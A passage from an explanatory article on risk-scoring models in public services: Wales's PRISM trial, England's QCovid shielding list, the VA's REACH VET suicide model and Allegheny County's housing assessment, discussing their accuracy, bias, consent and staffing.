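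This explanation fits the high-risk patients better than the rest. Multiplying the extra cost per patient in each group by the group's size shows that about 60% of the extra spending went on the 80% of patients at lowest risk, whom nobody had asked the practices to review. Staff logged in to PRISM only about eight times per practice, mostly to print lists for the payment scheme. So few logins seem unlikely to have changed the care of thousands of low-risk patients. Every practice had a period without PRISM before it started using it, so a general rise in the use of health care could have contributed. The researchers adjusted for such trends, but perhaps not completely.

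The trial also can't separate the effect of PRISM from that of the payments, because practices had to start the reviews when they got the software. It is good evidence that the package did not reduce admissions, but weaker evidence that the score itself increased them. PRISM's AUROC was 0.749, similar to other models of this kind, so poor accuracy is not an obvious explanation, although PRISM underestimated the risk of the patients most likely to be admitted.

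England had meanwhile committed £480 million to a similar scheme for 2014 to 2017. More than 95% of practices took part and most of them used a risk tool, but the planned national evaluation never took place.

### QCovid and the shielding list

From the start of the covid-19 pandemic, the government advised people in England at very high risk to "shield", which meant staying at home as much as possible. By February 2021, most people on the shielding list were there because of a particular diagnosis or treatment, or because their doctor had added them. That month the NHS ran QCovid, a model from a team led by the University of Oxford, on patients' records and added about 1.7 million people to the list.

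QCovid estimated a person's risk of catching covid-19 and dying from it. It used ethnicity and the deprivation of the person's postcode as well as age, sex, weight and illnesses, so two people who differed only in ethnicity or postcode could get different advice. Death rates in the first wave had been higher in several minority ethnic groups and in poorer areas, and a model without these inputs would probably have underestimated the risk for people in those groups and areas. Crowded housing and jobs that people couldn't do from home may explain much of the difference, but people at higher risk for those reasons need a vaccine as much as anyone else at the same risk.

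Hundreds of thousands of the people added to the list moved up the queue for vaccination. They also got a letter advising them to stay at home. This advice was much harder to follow for a bus driver or someone in a shared flat than for an office worker with a spare room.

If a person's weight or ethnicity was missing from their record, the NHS assumed a high-risk value. This made it less likely to miss people at high risk, but it also meant that alarming letters went to people at low risk, including some young women who had once had diabetes in pregnancy.

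Nobody can say with confidence how many lives the change saved, because England was already in lockdown, vaccination was moving quickly, and the shielding advice ended about six weeks later. The research on shielding in Wingfield, Sharabiani and colleagues (2021), in *Risk of COVID-19 in shielded and nursing care home patients*, and in *Comparison of COVID-19 outcomes among shielded and non-shielded populations* covers west London and the west of Scotland in the first months of the pandemic, before QCovid. Comparing shielded and non-shielded people is also difficult because those on the list were sicker to begin with.

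### REACH VET and the limits of predicting suicide

Since 2017, the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) has used a model to look for patients at risk of suicide. Its programme, REACH VET, runs the model monthly on the records of everyone who has had VA health care in the past two years. The original model was a logistic regression with 61 variables, such as recent suicide attempts, diagnoses, medications and emergency visits. The programme flags the 0.1% of patients with the highest scores at each VA facility, or about 6,300 people nationally. A coordinator tells the patient's clinician, who reviews the treatment, contacts the patient and may offer a safety plan or more appointments.

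GAO's *Veteran Suicide* (2022) found that the programme identified veterans whom other screening had missed. Patients often enter the top 0.1% during a crisis and improve afterwards anyway. To allow for this when measuring the programme's effects, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021) compared the change in flagged patients with the change in patients just below the cut-off. It then compared that difference with the same difference in 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

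Flagged patients had fewer mental health admissions and emergency visits, missed fewer appointments and were more likely to get a new safety plan. The share with a documented suicide attempt fell by 2 percentage points more than expected, or 5 points after adjusting for age and sex. But the programme had no significant effect on deaths from suicide or any other cause. The study was too small to rule out a benefit, since detecting a 10% reduction in suicides would have required about 430,000 patients. According to slides by McCarthy in *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a later analysis also found no effect on deaths.

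REACH VET was unlikely to have a large effect. In *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET suicide prediction*, Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025) recalculated the scores for five months of 2018.

| Average month in 2018 | Patients | Suicides within 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6,276 | 3.4 |
| All VA patients | 6,277,109 | 179 |

Patients the model flagged had 19 times the suicide rate of other patients, but only about one in 1,850 of them died by suicide within the month, and 98.1% of suicides were among patients it had not flagged. If the programme prevented a quarter of the suicides among flagged patients in that month, it would save about ten lives a year. Even a perfect model that flagged this many people would have a PPV of less than 3%, because suicides are so rare. The programme was running in 2018 and may have prevented some deaths among flagged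 patients, but Harris and colleagues think this made little difference to these figures.

The figures look better for suicide attempts and deaths combined. The PPV was 5.2%, and the model flagged 14.5% of cases. Preventing attempts may therefore be a more realistic aim for the programme than visibly reducing deaths.

### Women, race and the revised model

In 2024 the Fuller Project, a nonprofit newsroom, obtained the model's list of variables. Its investigation, published by The Markup as *V.A. Uses a Suicide Prevention Algorithm To Decide Who Gets Extra Help* (2024), reports that the model gave extra weight to being male, especially white and male, and to being "divorced and male" or "widowed and male", but gave no such preference to any group of women. The model also left out violence by a partner and military sexual trauma, which about one in three women and one in 50 men report to their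 VA clinicians. Both are linked to suicide among women veterans.

Matthew Miller, who runs suicide prevention at the VA, replied that the department had considered sexual trauma but that it was not among the most powerful predictors. That may well be true across all patients. The developers kept only the variables that improved prediction overall, and most VA patients are men, so a factor that mainly affects women can add little to the model even if it predicts their deaths well.

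Women made up 7% of the patients flagged in 2017 and 2018. That figure doesn't settle the argument, because it doesn't show what share of the women who died had been flagged. Neither McCarthy's evaluation nor Harris's reports accuracy by sex.

The VA revised the model in response to the criticism. Disabled American Veterans, a nonprofit, had already objected that the model used male veterans as its baseline (Government Executive, 2024), and a senator proposed a law to change it. *Senator seeks to overhaul VA suicide prevention algorithm favoring men* (Air Force Times, 2024) reported that the VA was considering several factors specific to women, including pregnancy and endometriosis, and would check the new version for bias before using it. The VA began using REACH VET 2.0 in June 2025. This version includes military sexual trauma and partner violence, and no longer uses race or ethnicity,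 according to *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025).

Harris and colleagues tested the original model, so their figures may not apply to the new one. If the programme still flags 0.1% of patients, each additional woman it flags will take the place of someone else. Removing race could have a similar effect, since white men would no longer receive extra weight. Whether these changes in who is flagged are worthwhile depends on how many people at real risk each version flags. The VA should publish those numbers separately for men, women and each racial group.

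### A housing score in Pittsburgh

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, has far more homeless people than places in supportive housing. Until 2020 it ranked people for these places using a standard interview called the VI-SPDAT. The interview could take 45 minutes. It asked about drug use and mental illness, and former clients worried that it could traumatise people again. It also predicted later harm poorly, and studies elsewhere had found it racially biased.

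In August 2020 the county replaced it with the Allegheny Housing Assessment (AHA), which uses records from jails, courts, child welfare, health care and homeless services instead of questions to the person. Three models predict whether, in the next year, someone will go to jail, have a publicly funded psychiatric hospital stay or visit an emergency department at least four times. Together they produce a score from 1 to 10. These outcomes are only proxies for the harm of being homeless, and a jail stay also depends on whom the police arrest.

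Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, studied 6,542 assessments of single adults before and after the switch. They counted people as served if they enrolled with a housing provider, although enrolment did not guarantee them a home.

| Share served | Black clients | White clients |
|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 14.5% | 17.6% |
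| After the switch | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| After the switch, assessed with the backup survey | 15.4% | 30.0% |

The interview had tended to give white clients higher scores. The new model scored white and Black clients about equally, and staff followed its scores, but the gap in services did not close. Much of the gap came from the county's backup for clients who were new to the county or had little data. Staff could ask these clients a short set of questions from the old interview, and the higher of the model's score and the score from these questions counted. Staff used this backup for 24% of white clients and 12% of Black clients, mainly because white clients had less data on record. Among clients scored without the backup, about 21% of white clients and 20% of Black clients were served (inferred from the published figures).

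The backup may have been fair. White clients were more often chronically homeless or disabled, which gave them priority for some housing. After adjustment for such factors, the racial gap among the 399 people who took the survey was no longer statistically significant, though a study that small could easily have missed a real difference. The pandemic also changed housing policy and the mix of people asking for help. An outside review before the launch had found that the models worked consistently across racial groups, but it could not have revealed a gap that arose from who got a second chance at a higher score.

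The county could keep the backup and check it, for example by offering the survey to a random sample of people with full records and seeing how many would move up the list. If many Black clients would move up, limiting the survey to people with thin records is putting Black clients at a disadvantage.

### Linking records

A public programme usually needs data from several agencies, while a hospital can learn a great deal from its own records. Allegheny County already had a data warehouse that combined data from different agencies. In Scotland, all of a person's health records carry the same personal number, which let the shielding researchers link nine databases. Places without such a number have to match records by name and date of birth, which is harder for people who move often or use more than one name.

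An agency also needs other agencies' data to find out whom its model missed. According to McCarthy's slides, reports from VA facilities identify only about one in three suicides among their patients, so the department relies on national death records. These records arrive late, so the evaluation published in October 2021 could use causes of death only up to the end of 2018.

Prediction models that rely on linked records cannot score people who have no records in the system. Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025) reports that about half of the veterans who died by suicide in 2022 had received neither health care nor benefits from the VA. REACH VET, the VA's suicide risk model, could not have scored most of them, however accurate it was.

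### Consent and public trust

Unlike patients who agree to a blood test, people whom an agency scores in the background may not know that anyone is assessing them until a stranger calls to say they are at high risk of suicide. Some veterans were grateful and asked how the VA had known, according to David Shulkin, who led the department when the programme began. Others may feel watched and stop confiding in their doctors, which would leave less information in their records for later predictions.

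Reusing records can also spare people questions they find intrusive. Allegheny's model replaced such questions with court and child welfare records, which were not created to allocate housing. In the Welsh trial, practices put up posters telling patients that they could withdraw their data from the research, but posters are least likely to reach people who rarely visit the practice.

In the UK, The Health Foundation's *The public’s views on the regulation of AI in health care* (2026) combined national polling with discussions among members of the public. According to the foundation's summary, people largely support AI in health care, provided it is accurate and humans oversee it. REACH VET meets the oversight condition because clinicians decide what to do about each flagged patient. It is less clear what the public would consider accurate when a model is right about one person in 1,850.

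The NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published *Towards Trustworthy, Equitable AI in the NHS* on 11 September 2026, after a meeting of experts and officials in July. In its announcement, *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (2026), the observatory calls for the NHS to build racial equity into its AI and to involve diverse communities early. It also wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory, according to Bone's *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (2026).

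Compulsory requirements would be a change. In a written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the health minister Zubir Ahmed said that the government had not centrally assessed how the growing use of AI in the NHS affects equality. NHS trusts choose their own tools and are expected to ensure equitable access to them. Involving communities early could be especially useful for population scoring because, before anyone gets a letter, they could say which records they would let an agency use and what kind of contact they would welcome.

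### Nobody to make the call

Scoring another million people costs a public body almost nothing, but staff must spend time on each person the model flags. The Welsh practices received a list of flagged patients but not the community teams that were meant to help them. In Allegheny, the score could only change the order in which cases were handled.

The VA did better by flagging a fixed share of patients, so that each facility can roughly predict its workload, and by tracking whether staff respond. In March 2017 clinicians tried to contact 43% of flagged patients. By September 2021 they tried to contact 99% and reached 89% of those. Even so, some coordinators told Nextgov/FCW that large caseloads and small teams made it hard to pursue veterans who didn't answer.

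Programmes can use scarce staff better by scoring fewer people. Ronald Kessler, the Harvard researcher who helped refine the REACH VET model, told Nextgov/FCW that the VA would do better to concentrate on patients who have recently been in hospital. He estimates that a model for this group would identify three times as many of those who later die by suicide, for the same money and effort. These patients also have fuller records, and staff can talk to them about follow-up before they go home.
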